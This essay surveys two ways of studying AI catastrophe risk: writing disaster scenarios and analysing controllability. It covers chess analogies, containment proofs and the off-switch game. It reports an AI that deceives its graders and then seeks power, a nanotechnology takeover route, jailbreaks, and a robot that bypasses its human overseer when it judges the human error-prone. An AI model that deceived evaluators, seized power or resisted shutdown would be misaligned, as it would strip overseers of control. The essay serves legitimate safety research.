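# Controllability or catastrophe scenarios: two ways to study how advanced AI could cause disaster

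## What the two lines of research ask

Many researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a disaster as bad as human extinction, but they have long disagreed about how to study the danger. Some write scenarios, which describe a sequence of events leading from an AI system, or from somebody's use of one, to a catastrophe. Others study controllability, which is whether people can reliably direct, limit, correct and stop an AI system, including one more capable than they are. The choice affects which precautions people support. Somebody who worries about an engineered pandemic will want better vaccines and tighter checks on laboratories that make DNA to order, while somebody concerned with controllability will mostly want to work on the AI system itself.

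Sceptics often ask how exactly an AI would kill everyone, and are told that the method does not matter. The disagreement resurfaced in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* answered the sceptics' question in outline, saying that people might turn very powerful AI into a weapon or might lose control of it. A professor writing in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* ranked five answers from the vaguest to the most precise. The vaguest was that we will never know, since only a superintelligence (an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could predict what a superintelligence would do. The professor called this an annoying catch-22.

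An AI investor told Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute, "The doomers never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad" (Nielsen 2023, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*). The standard reply is that they don't need to. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, make no claim about the specific steps by which a superintelligence would outwit people and kill them. They compare it to the chess program Stockfish, which will beat a human player even though nobody can predict which moves it will play.

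The sceptic in this exchange is asking for a route, which is the means of doing the harm in a scenario, such as a pathogen or a cyberattack. The reply is instead about who would win.

### Mass death, extinction and loss of control

It is often unclear which disaster people mean when they argue about AI risk. Axios pointed out that some people who talk of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found the same confusion among both sceptics and believers. Aidan Gomez, a critic of the focus on existential risk, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. Yoshua Bengio, who takes the danger very seriously, appeared to do the same with "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and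 "existential threat" in a 2023 article.

Mass death here means the death of hundreds of millions or billions of people. A catastrophe on that scale is still far from extinction. A disease that killed 99% of eight billion people would leave 80 million alive, close to the population of Germany. Extinction would require the survivors to die too, whether from the original cause or from the war, famine and breakdown that followed.

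Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions matter. It doesn't have to kill anyone, and it might last only an afternoon. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects or of its power to shape its future. Loss of control would therefore count as one if it permanently left humanity with no say over its future. This broad definition is close to that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia alongside extinction. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve the term for extinction, because most of the public argument is about extinction. Their usage is simpler, but it leaves out a world in which people survive under AI systems they can't overrule, which is one of the main worries of controllability researchers.

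Even careful readers can confuse disempowerment with extinction. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* makes one of the most cited arguments in the field. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey posted in November 2022, lists the argument's six claims. The fifth is that AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes will permanently disempower more or less all of humanity, and the sixth is that this will be an existential catastrophe. Neither claim mentions death, but Swoboda and colleagues describe the report as being about disempowerment that ultimately leads to extinction.

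People who expect an AI takeover disagree about how likely it would be to cause mass death. In a comment linked to *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, one writer thought a takeover reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. The writer guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people, so it would have little reason to kill them for the resources alone. The writer saw a larger danger in the AI building so fast that it wrecked the human habitat, and guessed that sparing the habitat might delay the AI by about a month. These guesses have no model behind them, but anyone who gives a single probability of doom has made a similar guess, usually without stating it.

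### An AI-assisted pandemic

One example shows how the two kinds of researcher divide the work. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) imagines a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design a virus combining the worst properties of several known diseases, and then help make and release it. Nielsen uses the story to lay out the usual objections and replies, and doesn't expect it to change anyone's mind.

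A scenario analyst would start with design and ask whether such a virus could exist. Nielsen says nobody knows for sure, but he thinks there is a considerable chance, because viruses with each of the properties are known and scientists are slowly getting better at engineering combinations. The analyst would also ask about uplift, which is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to do something, in this case something dangerous. A sceptic may say the cultist could have found it all with a search engine, so the uplift is close to zero. Nielsen grants that this was reasonable to say about early systems, but thinks it becomes less reasonable with each better system.

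The next steps are production and release, for which there is some precedent. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with real scientific expertise, and its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. According to the historian Charles Townshend, whom Nielsen quotes, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens, around five orders of magnitude fewer, which is a good reason not to assume that a group that makes a weapon will cause as many deaths as the weapon could. The comparison with a virus is imperfect, though, because sarin does not copy itself and spread between people.

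Because of that difference, the analyst has to treat spread as a separate step and ask how far the virus would travel before people noticed it, isolated the sick and found a treatment. The objection that Nielsen rates highest applies to this step: even if the virus is feasible and the cultist is real, societies have police, intelligence agencies, controls on laboratory equipment and screening of genetic sequences, and they would have superintelligent help of their own. The analyst then has to consider whether the disease would reach people who live in remote places or could shut themselves away, and whether those left could keep going. This last step determines whether the result is mass death or extinction, and the research organisation RAND has examined it for several routes.

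Suppose governments then made it impossible to order the necessary DNA. Whether the world would be much safer depends on substitution, which means replacing a blocked route with another that does comparable harm. Closing one route would help little if a cultist (or an AI system acting on its own) could simply turn to a different weapon, but it would help a lot if the alternatives were much harder or much less deadly.

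A controllability researcher can take the same story, ignore the virus, and ask about the AI system. Can its developer restrict it so that it refuses the cultist, and does the refusal survive tampering? Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful with pandemic agents. If tests show that a system will help with such requests, can people correct it, or will it only learn to behave well during tests? Can they stop it, and any copies, once it is running? The questions stay the same if a cyberattack replaces the pathogen, which is a large part of the approach's appeal.

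Asking whether a system can be controlled also leaves out who controls it. In this scenario the user wants a plague, and a system that did exactly what the user wanted would be under control. A developer's ability to restrict the system can conflict with a user's ability to direct it. Nielsen goes further and argues that the basic danger is the power such systems confer, whoever holds it.

In practice, capability thresholds depend on both kinds of work. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it must have stronger safeguards. Whoever decides which abilities are dangerous needs at least a rough scenario of how they could lead to disaster, and other people have to make sure the safeguards work.

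### The two halves of a threat model

A threat model explains how a dangerous system comes to exist and how it then leads to harm. This definition follows one by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, which appears on *Threat Models (AI)*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject. Shah combines a "development model" of how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do the full range of human cognitive work) with a "risk model" of how AGI leads to existential catastrophe. These two models don't correspond neatly to the two lines of research, because controllability is part of both. People might train a system that resists correction and might later fail to stop it.

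Many well-known arguments supply only a risk model or only a development model. Carlsmith's is mostly a risk model, in which capable systems that make plans and understand how power is useful will tend to seek it if their goals are even somewhat wrong. *Threat Model Literature Review* lists the missing development model as a weakness, because Carlsmith does not explain how anyone came to build such systems. The review adds that this makes it hard to derive concrete research questions from the argument.

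Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay on AI takeover has both a development model and a risk model. In her development model, a single company trains a system called Alex, first on large amounts of data and then with human feedback on many different tasks. She assumes that companies are racing, that this training method is powerful enough to produce a system that can advance science, and that the companies take only basic safety measures. In her risk model, this training makes Alex a good planner that understands it is a model under evaluation. It learns to look safe to the people grading it, and it seeks power once their control weakens. *Threat Model Literature Review* praises the clarity of her assumptions but questions whether she needed so much detail about training, since any method that produced a competent, creative planner would pose a similar threat.

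But even this risk model becomes less detailed towards the end. In the review's summary, Alex would defend itself against humans trying to regain control, probably by eliminating them, but the method is left open. Richard Ngo, in a similar argument, lists things a misaligned system could do, such as developing weapons, spreading disinformation and lobbying politicians, without explaining how any of them would play out. The reviewers do not object, which is unsurprising because they were judging each threat model by how well it helps to choose projects in alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The method of attack hardly matters for that purpose.

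José Luis Ricón's August 2022 Nintil essay, *Set Sail For Fail?*, divides the standard argument into three claims: people will develop AGI, its goals will conflict with human survival, and it will win. Ricón objected that the AI safety community had written a great deal over a decade or two about when AGI would arrive and why it might not do as it was told, but little about the specific scenarios that lead to catastrophe. Authors often just asserted that the AI would win, citing self-replicating nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement, or superhuman manipulation. Ricón found these hard to reason about because they might run into physical limits that nobody had examined properly.

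Ricón's own essay covers the other half and little else. He assumes that AGI exists, that safety research has failed and that the system has an openly harmful goal, then asks what the system could do without any of those three powers.

His survey of the literature is four years old and gives one well-read outsider's impression, with a reading list of about thirty items, rather than a count. People have kept writing scenarios since then. The LessWrong index now includes many later posts, among them "AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs" (2023), "How Misaligned AI Personas Lead to Human Extinction – Step by Step" (2025) and "A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI" (2026), but the titles alone don't show how many of them work out a route to disaster in any depth.

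Nintil suspects that there was so little work on routes to disaster in 2022 because of an idea that Yudkowsky named Vingean uncertainty. On this view, one can be confident that a very intelligent system will reach its goal and still have no idea how. Anyone who accepts the strong form of this idea has little reason to study routes. Nielsen offers different reasons. A detailed and convincing recipe for extinction would be dangerous to publish, so he thinks the vagueness that frustrates investors is "something to celebrate and preserve". Also, any path that a human can describe in detail by definition doesn't require superhuman intelligence, so the published scenarios may miss the plans that only a superintelligence could devise. And a strong enough argument would probably lead people to prevent the disaster it predicts.

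Nielsen's point about publication makes the gap harder to interpret. If careful people keep their best scenarios to themselves, an outsider who finds few convincing ones in print can't tell whether people haven't found more or have chosen not to publish them.

### The main positions

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of doom at 99.99% according to Axios, thinks the first question to settle is whether people can control a superintelligence at all. Ricón, writing on Nintil, comes closest to putting scenarios first. He wants more concrete cases and a world better able to contain hostile AI, as well as alignment research. Shah's definition on LessWrong is the closest to a statement that both approaches are needed, because under it a threat model must explain both how the dangerous system comes about and how the catastrophe follows.

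## The argument that the outcome can be predicted without the method

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first encountered the problem of predicting a greater intelligence while writing fiction. In a passage that opens *Vingean uncertainty*, he recalls trying to write something like the story of the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extended the problem to the real future. He wrote that science-fiction writers who extrapolated carefully now faced "an opaque wall across the future", and that people would have to discard their models once superhuman intelligence arrived. He listed human extinction as one possibility.

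If nothing about a superintelligence's behavior could be predicted, the outcome couldn't be predicted either, and nobody could be confident that it would kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky's concept of Vingean uncertainty is narrower. It means being unable to predict the specific actions of an agent smarter than oneself, while still being able to predict that the agent will achieve its goals.

### The premises

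With the parts that it needs from other writers filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. People will build an AI system that is much better than they are at choosing actions to achieve an aim.
2. They won't be able to predict its particular actions (Vinge and Yampolskiy).
3. They can still predict where those actions will lead, provided they know what the system is aiming at and that it is skilled enough to get there (Yudkowsky).
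4. Its aims will conflict with human survival, or with human control.
5. Its advantage in skill will outweigh whatever advantages people have.

It follows that people will lose, though nobody can say how.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that people can't predict a superintelligence's particular actions. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, makes the same point about IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by copying it. The entry limits this to prediction without a machine's help, since anyone can find out Deep Blue's next move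 by running Deep Blue.

The proof rules out only predicting every decision precisely, and Yampolskiy accepts that people might still make statistical predictions that beat chance. He also quotes two people who thought more could be predicted than Vinge's wall implies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that one could work out much about the world after superintelligence from the values of whoever creates it, and Michael Nielsen suggested starting with what the laws of physics exclude. A person can also predict a particular decision without matching the system's general intelligence, for example by guessing that an AI will try to keep its electricity supply.

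Yudkowsky explained in 2008 how an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. In his example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't guess which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he expects to reach the airport because the friend wants to get him there, plans well and knows the streets.

*Vingean uncertainty* gives a neater version of the argument. A spectator who knows little about chess watches Deep Blue choose among 20 legal moves and gives each a 5% chance. If Deep Blue is replaced with RandomBlue, an imaginary program that picks moves at random with those same probabilities, the spectator's forecast for the next move stays the same, but the forecast for the game is very different. A strange move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, but one from Deep Blue is probably a good move that the spectator failed to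 see. To forecast the game, the spectator needs to know only that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at chess.

Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they had given it that aim. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), doubts that future AI systems must have aims of the kind this argument needs. She imagines a machine built from a huge number of if-then reflexes that reliably tidies a house under familiar conditions. There is no reason to expect this machine to find strange new ways to tidy the house, or to seize control of anything in order to do so. Grace also thinks that training might give a system values close enough to human ones to be acceptable. The chess example doesn't help settle either question, because chess players have already agreed on what counts as winning.

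### What an 800-point lead predicts

Chess players routinely predict results without predicting moves. They use Elo ratings, which rise when a player does better than expected and fall when the player does worse. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

When A leads by 800 rating points, the exponent is −800/400, or −2. Ten to the power of −2 is 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, A should score about 99 points. The calculation uses only the two ratings and doesn't require predicting any moves.

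*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the chess program Stockfish a rating of 3700 and the human record as 2882. Under the Elo formula, that 818-point lead gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.991 per game. The human would score about one point in a hundred games, most likely from two draws. The post also shows that Stockfish rates some blocked positions as wins when a beginner can see that they are draws. It still beats people, so finding a few tasks that an AI system does badly wouldn't show that people could defeat it.

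But the formula requires ratings, which players earn by playing many games against one another under the same rules. Humanity has never played a superintelligence, so neither side has a rating for that contest. Anyone who says the gap is like the one between Stockfish and an amateur is assuming the rating difference that the prediction depends on.

### Handicaps, simple games and pinball

In the chess example, both sides also start with equal material, but an AI system that turned against people would probably start with far less than they have. Chess players can test the effect of an unequal start, because strong players often give weaker ones "odds" by removing some of their own pieces before the game.

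titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried this against Stockfish. titotal, a blogger with an estimated rating of about 1100, was some 2,400 points weaker than the version used, which by the formula means about one point in 1.3 million games. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won about 90% of the time. The method was to avoid serious blunders and trade off pieces until the extra queen decided the game. With Stockfish missing two bishops, titotal won two of the first four games. A missing rook was much less help, and titotal needed around 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. titotal concluded that people might similarly beat a smarter AI if they caught it early, while it still depended on them for electricity and servers.

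Readers of the LessWrong copy, *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It assumes its opponent will find the best reply, so it doesn't set traps that only a weak player would fall into. One reader compared it to an AI that won't send its plans to a laboratory because it assumes the staff are also superintelligent and would see their purpose. A program built to exploit human mistakes should be able to give away much more material and still win.

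A strong chess program can beat skilled players even when it starts with fewer pieces. Contributors to Leela Chess Zero, a program based on a neural network, have trained versions specially for such "odds" games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that one version, playing without a knight, beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes slow games played a year later, in which the program started without one of its rooks against 17 players, most of them young and two of them International Masters. The program won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. It therefore scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%, which under the Elo formula corresponds to a lead of about 155 points over opponents whose ratings averaged 2166. Every player who beat it did so with an accuracy of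 at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), grandmaster Larry Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat the program over 30 fast games in which it gave up its queen in return for a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of his two time limits. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best fast players in the world, had a winning score, 20 to 14.

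titotal was right that a large enough material advantage can beat superior skill, and a strong master can still expect to beat the specialised program when it plays fast chess without a queen. But people were poor at guessing how large the advantage had to be. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimated that losing its queen would cut AlphaZero, another superhuman chess program, from a rating of about 3500 to about 1500. Kaufman now thinks a human needs to be close to International Master strength, around 2400, just to break even at queen odds in fast games. These are different programs and the time limits matter, so the 900-point difference is only a rough measure of the error. Still, the handicap was the same, and the improvement came from better training and search.

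Extra thinking time helps the weaker side a lot. Playing without a rook, Leela Chess Zero had a performance rating of 2909 in fast games against leading grandmasters but 2321 in the slow Jerusalem games. People might not get that extra time outside chess. A reader of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* pointed out that a chess program has to wait for its opponent to move, while a much faster AI in the real world could act a thousand times before people acted once.

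In some games, extra skill stops helping very early, even without a handicap. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, gives a simple program for playing this game as an example of AI that people can check completely and fully control. The game is also an exception to his earlier rule of thumb that a predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence, because no surprising move would help the smarter player, however large the gap.

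Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on the world being more like chess than noughts and crosses, and preferably much more complicated than either. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich if it has too many possible strategies for people to search and its known rules don't let them rule out particular results. *Real is rich* lists ways to win a chess game without playing better chess, including bribing the referee, drugging the opponent and switching pieces when nobody is looking. Even a noughts-and-crosses program could in principle cheat. In an example on Arbital, such a program turns its circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

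The world is surely rich in this sense, but people can change the rules too. Two readers of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* argued about Operation Bernhard, the Nazi plan to forge British banknotes. One saw it as evidence that a determined outsider could easily bring down human institutions. The other replied that governments could have used tax and bank records to restore people's earlier balances and then issued a more secure note.

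A complicated world can also limit how much intelligence helps. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of 244 million, to about the size of a disk. Nobody can measure the starting position more finely than that, so a plan that depended on predicting such a system would fail even for a superintelligence. But an AI could often correct its course as it went instead of predicting, just as a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast.

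### Nanotechnology as a lower bound

Yudkowsky does describe a method, although he doesn't expect events to follow it. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It then persuades or bribes someone who doesn't know who is behind the request to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a microscopic factory that builds tiny machines, which copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment.

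Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound because it is meant to show the least that a superintelligence could do. If a human writer can think of a plan that would work, a superintelligence could use that plan too, and would presumably choose another only if it preferred it. Similarly, a chess teacher can prove that a position is winning by showing one line of play that forces checkmate, and the proof holds even if the winner plays a different line. Yudkowsky picked nanotechnology because he thought earlier analysis had already shown enough about what was physically possible.

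Some arguments about the example make no progress because of this. A sceptic explains why the tiny machines probably wouldn't work, and is told that this misses the point. That reply is fair if the sceptic thinks the whole case for danger depends on nanotechnology. But the plan was also meant to support the claim that an AI could start with little more than an internet connection and overcome everything people have. If the plan would fail, as some critics think, it no longer gives a lower bound, and somebody has to supply a different plan that works.

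Yudkowsky and Soares also use the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to make it believable that a system could work its way from a weak position to a winning one. In the story, an AI called Sable escapes its developer's control, gains resources and releases an engineered disease.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", distinguish capability from power. Capability is how well a system can do things, and power is how much it can change the world around it. People often use "intelligence" for both. In a widely used 2007 definition, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter measure intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, an ability that includes a good deal of power.

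The argument depends on how superintelligence is defined. One definition is a system that can achieve its goals nearly everywhere. Such a system would beat people almost by definition, but no set of mathematics and programming tests could show that a company had built one. Another definition is a system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Tests could provide good evidence that such a system exists, but it wouldn't necessarily beat people, because it could still lack the means to achieve its goals. An argument that uses the second definition to predict what people will build and the first to predict who will win leaves out the hardest step, which is showing that a system that outperforms people at cognitive tasks could also achieve its goals nearly everywhere.

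The obvious reply is that a capable system could gain power by earning money, breaking into computers, persuading people to help it, or accepting the access that its owners give it. A reader replying to titotal thought that a smart system with few resources would cooperate, make alliances, hide and gather strength, so in a story where it starts an open war from a weak position, it is playing worse than a human would. A chess program without a queen, by contrast, has to start the game while it is weak. This is a good objection to titotal's comparison, and it means that people can't count on catching a hostile AI early. But waiting is also risky for the AI, because its developer may retrain or replace it in the meantime.

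People sometimes cite history to support the claim that skill wins. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that people of the 10th century could not have contained people of the 20th, although both belonged to the same species. But if their brains were the same, the later people's advantage must have come from accumulated knowledge, machines and organisation. An AI system might start with much of the knowledge, since its developers train it on what people have written, but it would still have to get the machines and the organisation.

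Dubber and Lazar (2025) object instead that people mostly describe the risk of losing control in vague and a priori terms. They think that showing a catastrophe to be conceivable, or multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities, gives governments little idea of what to do. It may even encourage them to wait for clearer signs, on the assumption that AI won't suddenly become much more capable. Defenders can answer that the argument does support a course of action, which is either not to build such a system or to make sure beforehand that its aims are safe, and that people can follow this advice without knowing how the catastrophe would happen. But the advice gives little help to an official who has to choose between securing power stations and screening DNA orders. A general claim is more likely to be true than a detailed one, and for the same reason it rules out fewer courses of action.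 For example, the claim that people are damaging the climate is safer than a claim about greenhouse gases, but people need the more specific claim to know what to cut.

Other critics accept that there may be many ways to kill everyone but point out that some must be easier than others. They would identify the easiest and block those first. They could start with disease, starvation and missiles, which recur in published scenarios, although possibly only because people find them easy to imagine. Yudkowsky's side can reply that a superintelligence would switch to another method, possibly one nobody had thought of. Yampolskiy quotes a description of an agent whose winning strategies people couldn't recognise even if they glimpsed them beforehand.

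That reply is much more convincing for an AI with a huge advantage than for one that is only somewhat better than people. Blocking a route is like taking a piece off the AI's side of the board. The odds games suggest that a handicap can be enough to beat one program but not a better-trained one, so such precautions might work only for a while. Nobody could predict when they would fail without knowing how much each route contributes and how quickly AI systems are improving.

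A sceptic therefore can't refute the case for danger just by pointing out that nobody has described the method. If a system has a known aim and a large enough advantage in the contest it is actually in, we can reasonably predict that it will succeed even if we can't predict its moves. But the argument assumes the advantage is that large. To show that AI's skill would outweigh people's numbers, resources and head start, someone has to examine what the routes to disaster would require and how much power people are likely to give AI systems. The chess comparison can't provide that evidence. The premise that the system's aims would conflict with ours also needs separate support.

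## Proofs and arguments about whether advanced AI can be controlled

If people could reliably direct a superintelligence and switch it off, nobody would need to predict who would win a contest between the two. Several researchers have tried to settle with proofs whether such control is possible. Most of the proofs are valid, but they use exact definitions of control, and much of the argument is about whether those definitions match what people need.

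### Four ways to stop a car

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

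Yampolskiy argues that none of these gives people both safety and control. An explicitly controlled car will obey an order that causes a crash. Under delegated control, the AI makes the decisions, so people are no longer in charge even if it treats them well. Implicit and aligned control fall between these extremes, and he thinks they trade some safety for some control without guaranteeing either.

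He also offers a proof against explicit control, modelled on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). If somebody gives the AI the order "Disobey!", it can obey only by disobeying, so whatever it does, there is an order it hasn't followed.

This does rule out a machine that follows every order anyone could put into words. But the problem doesn't depend on intelligence. A soldier can't follow the order "Disobey!" either, and armies still control their soldiers. A car could answer it with a message that the order makes no sense and still be controllable. The paradox would be much more worrying if it also affected orders that people need to give, such as "stop", but Yampolskiy doesn't show that it does.

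He explicitly means complete control, with 100% certainty, and he supports his case with impossibility results from other fields. One comes from control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines. A regulator that works by correcting errors gets information about disturbances only from the errors they cause. A perfect one would have no errors and therefore no information to act on, so no such regulator can be perfect. This limit applies to every thermostat, but thermostats still keep houses warm.

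Yampolskiy accepts that people could trade some capability for some control, and that the resulting system might be very beneficial and present only a limited risk. But he doesn't think a limited risk is acceptable when the possible loss is human existence.

### The proof from the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, offer a proof that doesn't need paradoxical orders. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021. The proof builds on a 1930s result by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church about the halting problem. They showed that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever.

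The new proof shows that a perfect harm-checker would be such a procedure:

1. Suppose somebody has written a harm-checker, which takes any program and its input and always says correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful if T finishes.
3. The new program harms people if T halts. If T runs forever, the new program never reaches the harmful step.
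4. Give the new program to the harm-checker. An answer of "harmful" means that T halts, and an answer of "harmless" means that it doesn't.
5. The harm-checker can therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Since that is impossible, nobody can have written it.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program a general-purpose computer can, and that its input is as complicated as the state of the world. They conclude that no procedure can let the machine run in exactly those cases where it will do no harm.

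The proof works, but it relies only on properties that a superintelligence shares with an ordinary laptop (if one ignores the laptop's limited memory). Alfonseca and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't lead to nuclear war, and people still use their phones. The researchers doubt that people could be as relaxed about a superintelligence, but say that computability theory can't settle this.

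The main reply is that people can write programs that are easy to check, so they don't need a way to check every possible program. If a program has a built-in limit of a million steps, anyone can find out what it does by running it for a million steps in isolation. A checker could also reject any program that it can't prove harmless within an hour. It would reject many harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one. The theorem rules out only a checker that correctly classifies every program as harmful or harmless.

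Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software meets its requirements, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work within those restrictions. This is the most serious part of their case, but it is a judgement about engineering that the theorem doesn't support. They haven't shown that every useful superintelligence must be too complicated to verify, and their critics can't point to a verified system with anything close to that level of ability.

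### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers to build systems that come with a proof of safety or a calculated limit on the risk. They don't think testing can provide this, because testers can miss serious faults. For example, OpenAI's testers spent months on ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers want AI safety to follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

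The proposal has three parts: a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. Suppose an AI system orders supplies for a biology laboratory. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, for example that the chance of helping to release a dangerous pathogen must stay below one in a million per year. The world model describes what could follow from each order the system might place. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes. Where a full proof isn't possible, it may calculate an upper limit on the probability of harm.

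The verifier also helps answer another of Yampolskiy's arguments. He says that whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as smart as it is, so the controller would need its own controller, and so on without end. But checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A simple program can check each step of a formal proof that it could never have discovered. People would still have to make sure that the proof was about the right thing.

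The usual objection is that nobody can write an adequate model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. If the laboratory's model assumes that all staff follow the rules, a bribed technician could let the pathogen out even though the proof is valid. The specification is also difficult to write, because it may need mathematical definitions of "harm" and "cause", for which there are only theoretical proposals so far.

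An incomplete model can still be useful. Its writers can assume the worst about anything they don't know, such as whether a technician might take a bribe. They can also require the system to be safe under many models. Each cautious assumption makes the guarantee more believable but leaves the system with fewer actions it can prove safe. For example, if they assume that anyone might misuse anything, the laboratory won't be able to order much.

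*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that AI systems could learn the model from experience, instead of people writing it by hand, and build a simplified, symbolic version that a verifier could analyse. It cites research that measured how far such a simplification departed from the original. Learning the model this way could save a great deal of labour, but an error that is small in familiar situations could be large in situations nobody has seen, which Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect powerful AI to create.

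This approach brings back the question of how AI could cause a disaster, a question many controllability researchers hoped to avoid, because a guarantee covers only the kinds of harm that its model can represent. Somebody who knows how a pathogen could leave a laboratory would write a better model than somebody who thinks it doesn't matter how the disaster happens.

### The off-switch game

A machine might not need to come with a proof if it had good reason to let people switch it off. The worry is that almost any goal gives it a reason to stop them because, as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell (2016), shows when a machine would leave the switch alone.

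In the off-switch game, a robot can bypass the human and carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but only the human knows how good the plan is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the plan's value as drawn by chance before play begins, with the robot knowing only the odds.

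Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good (60%) | If the plan is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | +2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never makes mistakes | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, because the human stops the plan only when it is bad. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad.

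But people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, the value of waiting falls to 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 20%, waiting is worth 4, which is still more than acting at once. The two choices are equal at 40%. At 50%, waiting is worth only 1, so the robot bypasses the human.

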